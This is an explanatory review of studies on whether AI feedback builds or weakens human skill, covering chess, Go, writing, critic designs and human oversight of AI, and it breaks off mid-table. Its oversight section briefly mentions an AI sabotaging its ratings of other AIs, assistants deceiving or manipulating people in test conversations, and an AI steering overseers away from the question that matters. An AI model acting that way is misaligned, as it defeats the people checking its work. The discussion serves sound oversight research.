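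Reviews may also make players more alike. Riedl and Bogert compared the variety of openings, the first few moves of a game, in the 15 days before and after 42 updates to Lichess. Variety fell by 0.14 standard deviations after updates that involved the analysis feature and rose by 0.19 after other updates. The fall is barely significant by the usual test (p = .043), but it was larger and clearer when they compared 30 days on each side. Players who had requested more reviews were also more likely to repeat their recent openings. They may have found openings that work, so this isn't necessarily bad for an individual.

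### A button that reveals the best move

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani (2025) ran the experiment that best separates the effects of critique from those of answers. *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026) reports that the researchers recruited 216 chess club members who had trained for at least a year, about half of them 18 or younger. The members practised at home for 12 weeks against an engine that matched its play to their level.

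The project page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, shows what the students saw. At important moments, the program alerted them that there was a best move without revealing it. After they moved, it either confirmed that they had found the best move or showed and explained the one they had missed. The researchers also gave some students, chosen at random, a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted.

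Students without the button improved by 64%, and those with it improved by 30%. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, by one of the researchers, explains that students with the button played better during training and worse in tests without AI. The difference was still there in tests some weeks after the training ended, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*

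Students with the button also played 24% fewer training games. If learning were proportional to the number of games, this would have reduced a 64% gain to about 49%. Less practice could therefore explain 15 points of the 34-point gap between the groups, and the rest would have to come from learning less in each game. The harm came mainly from asking for help with positions that were difficult but within the student's reach. Help with trivial or hopelessly hard positions made little difference.

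The students understood the problem. One said that using the button "won't win me games against humans later on". Yet requests for tips rose from about five a game in the first week to 11 in the last. Students who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study lost less, but stronger players did not. When the researchers asked students what training they would choose in future, 40% of those with the button chose to have no tips.

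The experiment shows that students learned much less from the same critique when they could get the answer before trying to find it. It doesn't show how much anyone learned from the alerts and comments, because both groups received them. Glessmer reports that both groups improved more than club members outside the study, but the participants also played more chess, and people who sign up for 12 weeks of extra training probably differ from those who don't.

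### Go after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to control more of the board. Professionals had expected to stay ahead of computers for years, but in 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. In February 2017, the public got access to Leela, a program that could also beat the best professionals. For any position, it showed players several good moves, with the chance of winning after each and the likely continuation.

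Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, analysed 24,973 major professional Go games from 2015 to 2019. They used the program Leela Zero to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the best move. In the first 30 moves of a game, professionals had lost an average of 2.47 percentage points per move. After the release of Leela, an earlier program, this loss fell by 0.76 points, or about 30%. Each player makes 15 of those moves, so the improvement adds up to about 11 points over the opening.

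Every professional could use the new programs, so the study had no clean comparison group. But move quality had been stable for two years and rose soon after the release. It rose more among younger players, who were probably quicker to adopt the programs, and more in China and South Korea than in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was much lower. An earlier program that played far worse than professionals had brought no improvement. Weaker professionals gained somewhat more than stronger ones, which was not the case among the Lichess players.

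Leela Zero may rate players highly simply because they play like a Go program, so results against people are a fairer test. Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones before Leela Zero's release and 58.5% afterwards. Some of that increase could have come from younger players gaining experience, but the increase suggests that the better moves also won games.

Shin and colleagues (2023) studied a much longer period in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analyzing more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They found that after superhuman programs appeared, professionals made better decisions and more often played moves nobody had played before in the same situation.

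### How much is memorised?

Go openings repeat often enough for players to memorise a program's usual moves. Choi and colleagues' results suggest that much of the improvement could come from memorisation. Younger players improved by 0.203 points per move more than older ones over the first 30 moves, but by only 0.050 more over the first 180. By a rough calculation, about two-thirds of their extra gain came from the first 30 moves, and the rest averaged only about 0.02 points per move.

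Another explanation, from Choi and colleagues, is that players have more to learn from a program early in the game, when there are more possible moves and their consequences are harder to foresee. That is plausible, but memorisation would produce the same pattern.

The new moves that Shin and colleagues found don't rule out memorisation either. If a professional copies a program's move that no human has played, it is new to the record of human games even though the player didn't invent it. Shin and colleagues ran several tests of the memorisation explanation, but they studied only the first 60 moves, where memory helps most. Their findings can also fit with the loss of variety on Lichess, because players can abandon tradition and still all move towards the same program's choices. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now train by replicating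 the program's moves, and that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches its choices more than 37% of the time.

Players probably learned more than openings. In Choi and colleagues' study, the biggest mistake in a game, measured across all moves, became about 22% smaller. Players can't avoid large mistakes by memory alone, because they soon reach positions they have never seen.

Even so, players can improve without understanding why the new moves are better. A 2026 article in MIT Technology Review, quoted on a chess forum by towforce (2026), reports that even top players don't understand all of the AI's moves. In Go, a good move works whether or not the player can explain it. Similarly, someone who learned to reject bad arguments without knowing what was wrong with them would gain something useful but still lack much of what people mean by critical thinking.

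### Drafts, customers and contests

Feedback can improve a piece of writing without improving the writer. A person who follows every comment will usually produce a better draft, but may repeat all the same faults in their next piece. This may have happened in the trial with economics students, whose revised essays improved but whose later test results did not clearly improve.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a three-month experiment with patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues (2026). AI improved the lawyers' drafting while they had it. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than the comparison group. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. Autor and colleagues think the AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. The AI helped with drafting in general, so the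 experiment doesn't isolate the effect of critique.

Yao also cites a study of a call centre where an AI assistant helped staff answer customers. When the assistant broke down, staff who had used it still handled chats faster than before they got it. They may have learned from its suggestions, although they had also gained experience in the meantime.

Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. He couldn't observe their AI use, so he looked for signs of it in their practice, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Among users who had not reached elite contests, those with stronger signs of AI use after ChatGPT's release gained about 18 fewer rating points, a shortfall equal to 6% of the average gain. Among recent entrants who had reached a major university contest that bans AI, a larger shift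 towards these signs was associated with higher team scores, though the evidence is borderline (p = .055).

Yao suggests that the contest's qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, filtered out people who had AI do their practice for them and left those who had practised with it. That would explain the results, but his measure makes it hard to be sure, because someone who has become a better programmer will also solve more problems at the first attempt.

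### Do the same conditions hold for arguments?

The most encouraging results come from settings where people made their own move before they saw the feedback, the feedback was nearly always right, and the game's result eventually showed who had played better. Tournaments also gave players a strong reason to become good without the computer. No experiment has varied all of these advantages separately, so how much each one matters is uncertain, but the chess button is good evidence that moving before seeing the feedback helps.

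Acting first is the easiest condition to reproduce, because a person can write an argument, or decide what is wrong with somebody else's, before asking an AI critic. But nothing requires them to, and the chess students couldn't resist pressing the button even though they wanted to improve.

Accuracy is harder to guarantee. If one in five of a critic's objections is mistaken and a student believes them all, the student will learn some bad rules, such as dismissing any study with a small sample, however large the effect. A chess player who picks up a bad habit will eventually lose games because of it, but in an argument about politics or ethics, there may never be a result that exposes the mistake. Persuading an audience is a poor test of whether an argument is right, since AI can persuade people of false conspiracy theories too.

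Some arguments are easier to check than others. A programmer can run the code to see whether a critic found a real bug, and a forecaster can wait for the event. The evidence from chess and Go applies better to these cases than to an essay on whether a war was just. People could also practise on arguments whose flaws experts already agree on, but this would help with real disputes only if the skill transferred.

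Unaided tests are common in schools but rare in most jobs. They matter partly because they can reveal problems people might otherwise miss. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* reports that homework scores rose by 18% within six months of students' first using AI, while scores on closed-book exams fell by 20%. A teacher who saw only the homework could have missed that decline, and a manager who reads only AI-assisted reports could miss a similar one.

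Glessmer raises the possibility that the lack of a clear right answer could help. An AI comment that the learner still has to evaluate, like one from a classmate, could prompt more thought than an engine that reveals the winning move. But people would have to treat the AI's comments as suggestions, and those who consulted Shaw and Nave's chatbot usually accepted its answers even when they were wrong.

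## Which designs of AI critique build skill?

People often accept what an AI tells them, so researchers have designed AI critics whose feedback is harder to accept without thinking. Some explain the mistake a person is likely to make, some look for gaps in the person's own reasons, and some only ask questions. Most experiments on these designs measured whether people relied less on wrong AI output or felt that they had thought harder, neither of which shows that they became more skilled. Three teams also tested people without AI before and after they used the critic, and only one found a clear improvement, on a test taken minutes later.

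### Explaining the likely mistake

When an AI recommends something, it usually explains only why its own choice is good. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people more often want to know why the option they had in mind is worse. Their system therefore predicts what most people would choose and explains why the AI's choice is better than that one.

Participants picked the best of seven exercises for invented characters. Natalie, for example, is 62, retired and fairly inactive. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor group activities. In the contrastive explanation, participants read that many people would choose resistance training for her, and that it may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility. The one-sided explanation listed everything in favour of pilates and left out resistance training.

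Participants were randomly assigned to one of five groups. They chose exercises alone for five characters, then under their group's conditions for 14, then alone for five more. The AI was right about 10 of the 14. An exercise scientist's judgements determined the right answers.

| Help during the 14 practice tasks | Right afterwards, without AI | Matched the AI's wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
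| None | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice, once made | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the likely choice | 47% | 58% |

The unaided scores are adjusted for how well people did at the start. The 8-point advantage of the likely-choice contrast over one-sided explanations is probably real (p = .02 after correction for multiple tests), but it is less than half a question on a five-question test.

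The likely-choice group also beat a group that practised without AI by 15 points, but that comparison is less secure. The researchers dropped people who scored below 20% with the AI's help, but they describe no such rule for people working alone. The published statistics also imply that 87 people remained in the group without AI, compared with 125 to 146 in each of the others. If the groups started out the same size, the group without AI lost far more people, and those who stayed may have been unusual.

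Some of the improvement may also have come from learning facts rather than from better judgement. Someone who reads that pilates improves flexibility can use that fact for the next character who wants to be more flexible. The final test used the same seven exercises, so it couldn't show whether the improvement would carry over to anything else. A similar critic for arguments would have to explain why a tempting criticism misses the main flaw. In an invented example, it might write about the Counter-Strike argument, "Many people would object that the report of the stabbing could be false. But even a true report would cover only one player." This experiment didn't test whether such explanations would help people judge unrelated arguments better.

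The people who chose first and then read why the AI's choice was better received the closest thing to critique. Their unaided scores were not reliably higher than those of people who got one-sided explanations, but they were not reliably lower than the likely-choice group's either, so the experiment is poor evidence against commenting on people's own attempts. The chess students who learned most also moved before they saw any comment.

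None of the contrasts made people better at resisting wrong suggestions. The figures in the last column overstate overreliance, because the AI's wrong suggestions were the choices people were most likely to make anyway. Still, deciding before seeing AI advice had reduced overreliance in earlier research, but it did not here. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that an explanation aimed at a person's own choice is more persuasive, even when the AI is wrong. This is a risk for any critic that tailors its objections to the person.

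### Looking for gaps in a person's reasons

An AI critic can also examine people's reasons for a choice. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, Tian, Amin and Yin (2026) asked people to predict whether houses in Ames, Iowa, sold for a low, medium or high price. People gave their answer, selected the facts about the house that supported it, and said how confident they were.

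The AI then calculated its own confidence in the person's answer using only those facts, and checked how it would change with one fact added or removed:

*change = confidence with the extra fact − confidence without it.*

Suppose someone predicts a high price for a house because it is large and in good condition. In the researchers' example, the AI's confidence based on those two reasons is 67%, and it rises to 78% when the AI adds that the house has three bedrooms. Because this 11-point rise is above the 4-point threshold, the critic treats the bedrooms as a gap in the person's argument. It asks how considering them would change the person's confidence, and only then shows its own estimate. It also shows how much difference the bedrooms made in past sales, which is only about 3 points in this example, so the person has some reason to think the AI gives them too much weight.

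The critic looks for two other problems in the same way: facts that weaken the person's case, and a strong case for a different price. It never shows its own prediction.

Tian and colleagues analysed results from 402 people who had either this critic, an AI that recommended an answer, an AI that listed evidence for and against each price, or no AI. Each AI group judged five houses alone, ten with help and another five alone. When the AI's prediction was wrong, 54% of the critic group's final answers matched it, compared with 67% in the group that got recommendations. When the prediction was right, the critic group also matched it less often (72% compared with 80%).

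The second difference matters more than it seems to, because the AI was right about eight of the ten houses. By a rough calculation, the critic group avoided one of the AI's errors for every 40 houses but missed one of its right answers for every 16. Such a critic is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong prediction does at least two and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could be true in medicine or auditing, but it's unlikely to be true for guessing house prices. Overall accuracy didn't differ reliably between the critic group and any other group.

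"Overreliance" is also an awkward term here, because the critic group never saw the predictions it was supposedly relying on. Some of the drop from 67% to 54% could come from hiding the answer, which doesn't require an elaborate critic. People working alone would also have made some of the same mistakes, but the published comparison of reliance leaves that group out.

The reduction appeared mainly among people who knew more about property markets, had a university degree or described themselves as very familiar with AI. People in that last subgroup had judged houses worst on their own and relied heavily on recommendations when they got them. However, the subgroup included only about 22 people in each AI group, and the researchers compared many subgroups on many outcomes, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

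Tian and colleagues did measure unaided skill, and found no significant difference between the groups in how much it changed (p = .31). While people had the critic, the answers they gave before seeing its comments seemed to improve more than those of the other AI groups. That advantage could easily have been chance, and it didn't fully carry over to the last five houses. The researchers suggest that the critic may have tired people out, a problem that also makes the month-long study of news judgements hard to interpret. Each unaided test had only five houses, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain or loss.

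### Making people stop before they accept

Cognitive forcing means adding steps that make people think before they can accept an AI's output. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested it on writing tasks, such as reorganising the minutes of a council meeting or analysing product reviews. The 214 participants saw the AI's plan and the draft based on it for each of five tasks. The researchers had put one error into each of three plans, such as a missing essential step.

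One group picked a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed, either by choosing from a list or by writing their own answer. Another picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed. A third did both, and a fourth just clicked a button to proceed. Everyone then wrote feedback, which showed whether they had noticed the error.

People who looked for assumptions accepted the flawed work least often, and people who imagined a step failing accepted it most often. This difference was reliable (p = .008 after correction), but neither group differed reliably from people who only clicked a button. The comparison therefore shows that looking for assumptions works better than imagining a failure, but it doesn't show that either works better than no question at all.

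A second analysis in the same paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, seems to reverse the result. In this analysis, looking for assumptions cut the odds of judging the work correctly by more than half compared with no question (odds ratio 0.45, p = .002). It also ranks the four groups in the opposite order from the raw scores, and shows people judging flawed work more accurately than sound work, whereas the raw scores show the reverse. The simplest explanation is that the researchers accidentally modelled the odds of a wrong judgement instead of a right one. If so, looking for assumptions more than doubled the odds of a correct judgement. Until the researchers clear this up, the experiment can't settle whether the question helps.

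People's ratings of their own thinking didn't reflect these results. All four groups, including the people who had only clicked a button, gave similar ratings of how much critical thinking they had done (p = .61). Participants rated answering both questions as more helpful than answering either one alone, but it didn't make their judgements reliably more accurate than answering only the assumptions question.

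The researchers also interviewed 12 other people who had tried the two questions and the plain button. None thought the plain button supported critical thinking best. People may notice the lack of a prompt only when they can compare designs, which is another reason to distrust surveys that ask people how AI has affected their thinking.

Ghosh and colleagues didn't test anyone without AI afterwards. A well-timed question could improve a decision, as a checklist does, without people learning to ask it themselves.

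### A semester with a Socratic partner

Longer use gives people more chance to form a habit. In *Critical Thinking with Generative AI*, Zahra, He and colleagues (2026) built ChatGPT into an undergraduate statistics course for a semester. Students were supposed to think about a problem alone, discuss it with ChatGPT and then report how their thinking had changed. The instructors prompted ChatGPT to be warm and to teach Socratically, by asking questions. They gave marks on assignments for how well students had used it.

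The 14 students took the Watson-Glaser test before and after the course.

| Part of the test | Average percentile before | Average percentile after |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing conclusions | 44 | 37 |
| Evaluating arguments | 36 | 36 |
| Recognising assumptions | 33 | 37 |

None of the changes was statistically significant. Students rated their knowledge of statistics and AI much higher at the end, but students can feel more competent without reasoning better.

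Zahra and colleagues give three possible explanations. First, a semester may be too short to raise scores on a general test that deliberately leaves out what the course taught. Second, most students used ChatGPT to check their answers, not to challenge them. They pasted in finished work, asked questions such as "are all of my answers correct?", and often copied the reply underneath unchanged. Third, the course had no tasks devoted to criticising ChatGPT's output.

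The chat records support the explanation about checking. Of 442 student messages, 22% were general requests for improvement and only about 12% asked the kind of question that the course was meant to encourage. For example, one student asked how someone who didn't know what a confidence interval was might misinterpret it. These proportions hardly changed over the semester. ChatGPT also tended to end with questions that students could answer without thinking, such as "Does that make sense?", and they often typed a short yes and moved on.

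That doesn't prove that a more challenging partner would have raised the scores. With only 14 students and widely varying scores, the test could have missed a helpful or harmful effect. No class took the course without AI, so the students might have done better or worse without it. The Taiwanese trial of ChatGPT's Study Mode had comparison groups and found a benefit. The flat result here is therefore a reason for caution about Socratic AI, but it doesn't settle whether the approach works.

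### How a questioning critic works

*Critical Inker*, a writing tool from the MIT Media Lab, is designed so that students can't just quickly agree (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026). It gives no feedback while people write an essay. When they ask for an analysis, a language model picks out the claims and the reasons for them, and separates reasons that support a claim on their own from reasons that work only in combination. It then judges each link in turn, checking whether the claim follows if the evidence is assumed to be true.

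The tool can present its results in two ways. In one, it marks the faulty links in red and explains what is wrong. In the other, a chatbot asks about one link at a time, for example how a reason supports a claim. The chatbot is instructed not to give the answer. It attaches a comment to the essay, as a reminder to fix the problem, only after the writer has put the problem into words. The writer therefore has to do the step that many of the statistics students skipped.

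This works only if the analysis is right. Hugenroth and colleagues tested the first stage on 100 essays that people had already annotated, and the model's account of how reasons and claims were connected overlapped 91% with the human annotations. They tested its judgements of validity on 100 pairs of short sentences from a standard dataset, and it got 87% right. If it did equally well on real essays, it would misjudge about one link in eight. Real essays are probably harder, because most everyday reasons make a claim more likely without proving it, and a label of "valid" or "invalid" can't express that.

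A mistake could do more harm in the chatbot version. A writer can read a mistaken explanation in red and disagree with it, but if the chatbot keeps asking about a sound argument, the writer has to search for a flaw that isn't there and may invent one. The tool also takes the evidence as given, so it will miss false facts, as the questioning AI did with the Equality Bill.

Seven people tried *Critical Inker* in a pilot, three with the red marks and four with the chatbot. One chatbot user liked that it "let me think for myself instead of just writing it for me". Another complained that it asked a question that the next few sentences already answered, but said that arguing about it helped develop the point. The pilot did not measure essay quality or anyone's skill, so these comments show only that some people find the idea appealing.

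### Will people put up with it?

A critic that demands effort can help only if people keep using it. Tian and colleagues asked people who had used their critic whether they would rather have had a direct recommendation, and 75 of 102 said yes, while 22 preferred the critic. The critic's users also found the task more mentally demanding than people who got recommendations did. Those who disliked the critic complained that it gave them too much information and made them doubt themselves more, while those who liked it said that it left the decision to them. They hadn't tried the recommendations they were comparing it with, though most people know that kind of help well from ordinary chatbots.

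Criticism can also be unpleasant. In the exercise experiment, people whose own choices the AI criticised felt less competent, less free to choose and less connected to the AI than those who read a contrast before choosing. They didn't find the task significantly more demanding, so the discomfort seems to have come from being corrected, not from extra effort. Saying that "many people" make the mistake may spare their pride and teach them at least as much.

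Effort doesn't always put people off. Of the 12 people Ghosh and colleagues interviewed, 10 said they would want at least one of the two questions in their everyday AI tools. Half preferred the assumptions question, which they found a natural way to review a draft. But they were talking to a researcher who had just observed their thinking for an hour, and they had no deadline. They might feel differently if they had to answer the same question ten times a day.

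Companies that choose designs by user satisfaction may pick an AI critic that people trust too much over one that teaches them more. Buçinca and colleagues found no correlation between how competent people felt and how much they had learned. People who scored higher on feeling connected to the AI, a measure that included trust, followed its wrong suggestions somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.22).

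Designs that demand thought may also most help the people who need them least. People who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking got 52% right after the likely-choice explanations, while those who scored low got 42%. The house-price critic reduced overreliance among graduates but not clearly among others, and people with less education had a lower opinion of it.

Tian and colleagues suggest lighter versions that raise only the most serious problem or let people skip steps. These would reduce the burden, but the chess students asked for more and more tips when they could choose at every move. Yet many chose to have no tips in future training. People may be more willing to accept a demanding critic if they decide before they start work.

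## Can people who rely on AI critics oversee more capable AI?

Weakened judgement in a student mostly harms that student, but in someone whose job is to check an AI system, it harms everyone who relies on that system. Nobody has followed overseers for long enough to find out whether AI critics make them better or worse at the job. But recent experiments show where human judgement adds to an AI's, and how easily people stop contributing it.

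### Why a more accurate team could be a weaker safeguard

People can't reliably judge a very capable AI's work on their own, so they need AI critics. Critics make mistakes too, so people have to judge the critics' objections and notice what they missed. If using critics every day weakens people's judgement, people will also get worse at checking the critics. Recchia and colleagues call part of this problem a "dependency trap", in which people want AI to help where their own judgement is unreliable but need good judgement to know whether the AI is reliable.

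AI overseers may also share blind spots with the systems they monitor (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*). If a critic and the model it checks learned the same false claim from similar text, both will probably accept it, and only a person who knows better will object.

The least certain step in this argument is the loss of judgement. People often check an AI's work less when it is usually right, but most of the evidence that they become worse at judging without it is short-term or inconclusive.

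One reply is that only the team's accuracy matters. The Swedish radiologists found more cancers with AI, and few patients would give that up to keep their radiologist skilled at working without it. If a person and a critic together catch more errors than before, it may not matter that the person would catch fewer alone.

The reply works as long as the AI keeps making the same kinds of errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a critic misses 20% of an AI's errors and a practised person catches half of those, so 10% get through. A better critic misses only 10%, but the person now checks less and catches only a fifth of those, so 8% get through and the team has improved. Then the AI starts making a new kind of error, which either critic misses 60% of the time.

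| | Familiar errors that get through | New errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Older critic, person catches half of its misses | 10% | 30% |
| Better critic, person catches a fifth of its misses | 8% | 48% |
| Better critic, person catches half of its misses | 5% | 30% |

The second team lets fewer errors through than the first only if new errors make up less than about a tenth of all errors. Above that, the first team does better. A test that used only familiar errors would favour the second team and miss this reversal.

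The example assumes that someone who is worse at catching familiar errors will also be worse at catching new ones. That is plausible, but a person could lose practice at spotting routine flaws and still notice something strange. The argument shows that somebody needs to keep the skill, but an organisation could keep a few specialists in practice instead of every user. It could also use several critics that fail in different ways.

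A more basic objection is that the person may add nothing even with current AI. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments that found people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the person, the team typically did worse than the AI alone.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) argues for keeping people involved even when an AI is better on average, because it can still fail on particular problems that people get right. People are also the final authority on what they want, and their values change. A capable AI might also sabotage its ratings of other AIs, so overseers need some judgement that doesn't come from it.

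### Evidence or verdicts

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what an AI assistant should show an overseer. They asked online workers to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate, such as one about phosphorus and nitrogen acting as fertilisers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers had already judged each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the right answer.

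The assistant split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotes, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. On its own, it judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual workers without help. The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how much the usable runs agreed.

The AI assistant's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences, and it got only 60.5% of these right, compared with 71.3% for the workers' majority vote. Leaving these sentences to the workers and the rest to the assistant raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, higher than either achieved alone. But Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so it might work less well on others.

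They then split new sessions among ten groups of about 72 workers. One group had no help, and each of the others saw different parts of the assistant's output. These are some of the results on the 280 difficult sentences. The figure marked "about" is a rough calculation from the other published figures.

| What workers saw | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
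|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Verdicts with reasoning helped people a great deal when the AI was right and misled them about as much when it was wrong. The harm was statistically significant (p < .001), and it counts as overreliance in the strict sense because people without help judged the same sentences more accurately. This happened even though the assistant carried several warnings that it could be misleading.

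Workers who saw only the search results and quotes improved when the AI was right and did no worse when it was wrong. The quotes came word for word from web pages, so they could be useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. Overall, this group did better than workers without help (p = .023), but the researchers compared nine kinds of help with none, so one such result by chance was fairly likely. The group did not do reliably better than workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts.

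Another group read two arguments from the AI, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". They did not overrely on the AI, but they got 64.9% right, which was no improvement. This was a weak test of debate because they had about twice as much to read as any other group and the AI had not been trained to argue both sides.

The best kind of help depends on how often the AI is right. If the rates in the table held elsewhere, verdicts with reasoning would produce more right answers than quotes alone when the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some other kinds of help beat quotes alone on sentences where the AI was more confident. A company that wants the highest accuracy today may therefore be reasonable to show people the verdicts, even though verdicts do the most harm when the AI makes the errors that people are there to catch.

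Bonuses for accuracy didn't solve the problem. The researchers offered some workers a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their answers were right. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, workers without AI help scored 67.1% with this offer and 61.4% on hourly pay alone. But among workers offered the bonus, those who saw the AI's verdicts still did much worse on these sentences than those without AI help. Rewards for correct answers seemed to help in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, but they came with immediate feedback, which may have mattered more.

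### When the workers got better

Jain and colleagues later tested the same pool of workers again, with an average of 471 people in each of four groups. Unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult ones it was 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the earlier ten-group experiment.

The quotes no longer helped, and the fullest version of the assistant, which showed reasoning, verdicts and the AI's confidence, now made workers less accurate. Those who saw it got 70.0% of the difficult sentences right, 4 percentage points less than workers with no help (p = .004). The assistant hadn't changed, but an adviser that is right 60% of the time is less useful to someone who is right 74% of the time than to someone who is right 67% of the time, and deferring to it lowers the better judge's accuracy more.

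The rise in unaided accuracy is encouraging, because many of the workers had presumably practised with AI help. However, it isn't a clean test of what the AI did to their skill:

- The researchers compared two rounds of a changing pool, not the same people before and after. Weaker workers may have left.
- Some workers had practised alone, some with one or more versions of the assistant, and some on fact-checking tasks for other Google teams.
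- No comparison group practised without AI for the same time, so the workers might have improved more, or less, without it.

A better comparison may be possible with the same data. In the ten-group experiment, each worker was in only one group and spent up to three hours with one kind of help or none. If enough of them returned for the later unaided test, the researchers could compare their scores by the kind of help they had practised with. Jain and colleagues don't report this comparison, and later sessions open to everyone would have made differences between the groups harder to detect.

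The researchers acknowledge that practice may also have contributed to their main result. They reached 91.3% overall by combining the AI's confident verdicts with majority votes from workers who saw the quotes, two points more than with unaided workers. But some of the workers who saw quotes had done the task before, whereas the unaided workers came from the first round. When practised workers judged the difficult sentences without help, the combination reached 90.3%.

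### When the AI is confidently wrong

Dividing the work by the AI's confidence directs people to the right cases only if the AI is unsure when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues tested this approach on a much wider range of tasks, including science questions, long documents and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. They used one set of questions to choose the rules for dividing the work and tested those rules on 952 others.

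OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 68.9% right, while majority votes of ordinary people got 49.9%. The best combination of the two reached 69.3%. The study was too small to show whether the 0.4-point gain was real, but it clearly wasn't large.

On 8.9% of the questions, the AI was wrong and the human majority was right, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have scored about 78%, but no such rule was available. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. An overseer who checked only the AI's low-confidence answers would miss many of its mistakes on the kind of task where oversight matters most.

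Those tasks also show why people may still be useful. In one set of conversations, people tended to notice when an assistant was socially manipulating someone, while the AI tended to notice technical threats, and their errors hardly overlapped. The numbers were small, but if the pattern held, it would be a good reason to use human judges for some kinds of problems, however confident the AI is.

Xu and colleagues also gave people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, on questions where the AI was least confident. The following figures are for individual answers, not majority votes.

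| | Without suggestions | With the AI's two suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| All 122 questions | 28.4% | 38.3% |
| AI's main answer right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI's main answer wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

When the AI was wrong, people still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. Xu and colleagues describe this as overreliance, but accuracy on those questions was slightly higher than without suggestions, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people would have got these questions wrong anyway, so the AI often replaced one wrong answer with another. The result is still disappointing for oversight, because people provided little protection against the AI's mistakes. The comparison may also understate what people add, since the group without suggestions could use the internet and other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them entirely.

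In a third version, the AI broke each question into parts and asked people only about the parts it was unsure of. This helped on some factual questions and on long documents, but the final answers were wrong on every deception task tested. In a conversation about gardening, for example, the AI asked people about gardening instead of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. When an AI chooses what the overseer looks at, it can leave out the only question that matters, and then even a highly skilled overseer can't help.

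### When the gains are larger than the losses

AI help can also improve human checking without causing much overreliance. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied debt cases in Los Angeles. Defendants don't respond in 94% of debt cases there, which lets the company that bought the debt ask the court to rule in its favour by default. Court attorneys have about four minutes on average to check the paperwork against more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases that the court had approved and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether.

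Their assistant gave a recommendation on each requirement and quoted the supporting passages in the case file, which reviewers could click through to check. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. After 80 minutes of training, the students had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases.

With the assistant, students were on average 5.3 percentage points more accurate per requirement and 25.9% faster. They followed some wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had judged correctly, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes and gained more accuracy from its correct advice than they lost from its wrong advice. They also did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though these differences could be due to chance.

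Verdicts with reasoning probably worked better here than in Jain and colleagues' experiment, where they produced little or no overall gain, because the AI was right more often. It was right 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement, compared with 60.5% on the difficult sentences. Confirming a payment date on a given page of a case file is also easier than settling a disputed fact from scattered web pages. The students gained most on requirements that involved searching many pages for a single fact.

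Much of the improvement came from students no longer rejecting sound cases, which matters to a court but is different from catching more defects. On the 11 reviews of cases with defects serious enough to block judgment, students using the assistant caught nine and the others caught eight. The difference was larger for requests for too much money, where students using the assistant caught 17 out of 18 and the others caught 11. With so few defects, the study can't show how well the students would find rare, serious errors.

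The students were also new to the task, and Worledge and colleagues didn't test them afterwards without the assistant. A court that adopted the assistant could learn more by testing staff on cases they had to review alone, once before the assistant arrived and again months later.

### Approving what an agent does

AI agents can run commands or send messages, so people may have to judge what an AI is about to do as well as what it has written. By default, users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long had to approve its actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how new and experienced users supervised the agent.

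| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% | about 9% |

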